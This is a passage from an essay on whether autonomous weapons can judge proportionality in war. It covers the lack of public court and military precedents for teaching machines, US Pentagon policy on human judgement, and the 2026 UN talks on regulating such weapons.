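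The philosopher Susanne Burri defends autonomous weapons along these lines. In her view a robot need not be a sophisticated moral reasoner, provided that a conscientious commander sends it only where she can identify beforehand conditions that make its attacks permissible. The person supplies the judgement and the robot only checks the conditions. Sparrow comes close to agreeing in *Robots and respect*. He finds that none of the criticisms he reviews there proves that such weapons could never be used ethically in certain limited roles, but he thinks their use against insurgents, or against infantry in cities, is unlikely to be ethical for the foreseeable future. (He goes on to look for a deeper objection, based on respect for the people the robot attacks.)

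### Too few decided strikes

Someone might still hope to use cases to teach a machine proportionality in a city, as McLaren hoped to use the engineering board's opinions to give "public safety" a meaning. That requires decided cases, and very few are public.

The Yugoslavia tribunal indicted 161 people, but its judgments seldom depended on proportionality. Besides the finding on the football tournament, two are especially well known. In 2011 trial judges found that Croatian artillery fire at the apartment of a Serb leader in Knin was disproportionate, but in 2012 the appeal judges rejected their analysis because it did not concretely assess the military advantage. In 2013 trial judges found the destruction of the Old Bridge in Mostar disproportionate, but in 2017 the appeal judges overturned the conviction because the bridge had been a military target. A case base that stopped at the trial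 judgments would include both findings but not the appeal rulings against them.

Courts also tend to describe clear cases. In a 2006 judgment on targeted killings, Israel's Supreme Court gave the example of a sniper who shoots from his porch. Soldiers may shoot back even if they might hit a neighbour, but they may not bomb the building from the air and hit scores of residents and passers-by. The court said the hard cases lie between these extremes and need to be examined carefully, one by one.

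Rulings on extreme cases settle few others, as a small calculation shows. Suppose reviewers describe a strike by only two numbers, the expected civilian deaths from 1 to 20 and the value of the target from 1 to 5. There are then 100 kinds of strike. If a court rules that 15 deaths are excessive for a target of value 2, then 15 or more deaths are also excessive for any target of value 2 or less, which settles 12 kinds. If it also rules that 1 death is not excessive for a target of value 3, that settles 3 more, because the same holds for more valuable targets. The other 85 remain open. A single further ruling that 6 deaths are excessive for a target of value 3 would settle another 33. Real strikes differ in many more ways, including how certain the target is and whether the attacker could wait, so real precedents would leave far more open.

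Criminal verdicts are also hard to use. A conviction shows that the judges found an attack unlawful, but an acquittal may show only that the prosecutor didn't prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. A program that stored acquittals as examples of proportionate attacks would include many attacks that no court had found proportionate.

Armies have far more material than courts, but they keep most of it secret. In 2021 The New York Times published the American military's confidential assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria, which it had obtained through freedom of information requests and lawsuits. None of the assessments recorded a finding of wrongdoing. Even the general rules can be hard to see. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story from June 2026, says the current American targeting doctrine is unclassified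 but unpublished, and the public can read only an outdated version from 2018.

Access to the files wouldn't solve the whole problem. Investigators of a strike often focus on whether civilians died and may say little about whether the expected deaths were excessive. A program that learned from the 50 or so approvals in 2003 would have no example of a refusal and would probably approve everything.

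The engineering board's 650 or more published opinions are a far better supply of cases. They give reasons, cover acceptable conduct as well as misconduct, and all come from one body interpreting one code. Decisions about strikes come from different courts and armies, under rules that aren't quite the same. The statute of the International Criminal Court, for instance, makes an attack a crime only if the harm would be "clearly" excessive.

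An army could instead use the Andersons' method, asking experts to judge invented strikes. This would avoid the problem of secrecy, and the army could concentrate on the difficult cases in the middle. But the experts would have to agree, and the committee that considered this in 2000 expected them to disagree. They would also be judging from complete descriptions, while the machine would have to work from poor data, such as a blurred picture of a truck.

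### Human judgement in current policy

American policy uses the word "judgement" but doesn't settle this dispute. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires designs that allow commanders and operators "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each attack. An officer can exercise judgement in Burri's sense by choosing the area, the type of target and the time limit, so the directive is compatible with a robot that has no judgement of its own.

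Pentagon policy may be changing. NDTV reports that the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says that future wars may require completely autonomous systems, while acknowledging serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Formosa Deportiva's Spanish version of the story, *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, adds that a presidential memorandum in early June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, a period that ended in September. Tan (2026) complained in July, in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, that nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

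The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, wants a treaty that would ban two kinds of autonomous weapon and restrict the rest. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the bans would cover weapons whose effects are unpredictable and weapons that directly target people. The ban on unpredictable weapons addresses Arkin's worry about networks that learn, and could exclude many such networks. The ban on targeting people would forbid even a machine that outperformed soldiers, so justifying it requires something like the right-reasons argument, or doubt that anyone could show such a machine to be better.

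The parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons did not adopt these bans at their review conference in Geneva in November 2026. They gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Ziegler (2026) took a less hopeful view in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block an agreement.

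Howard had proposed a more modest job for such a group. The 1977 protocol already requires states to review whether a new weapon would be lawful, though few confirm that they do so regularly. He wants the experts to specify what an autonomous weapon must be able to do, including how it should judge proportionality, and he wants states to test the weapon in realistic scenarios. States could keep the design secret and show only how the weapon performs. But the examiners would need to know which attacks in the test were excessive, and they would have no published decision to consult for most of the difficult cases.
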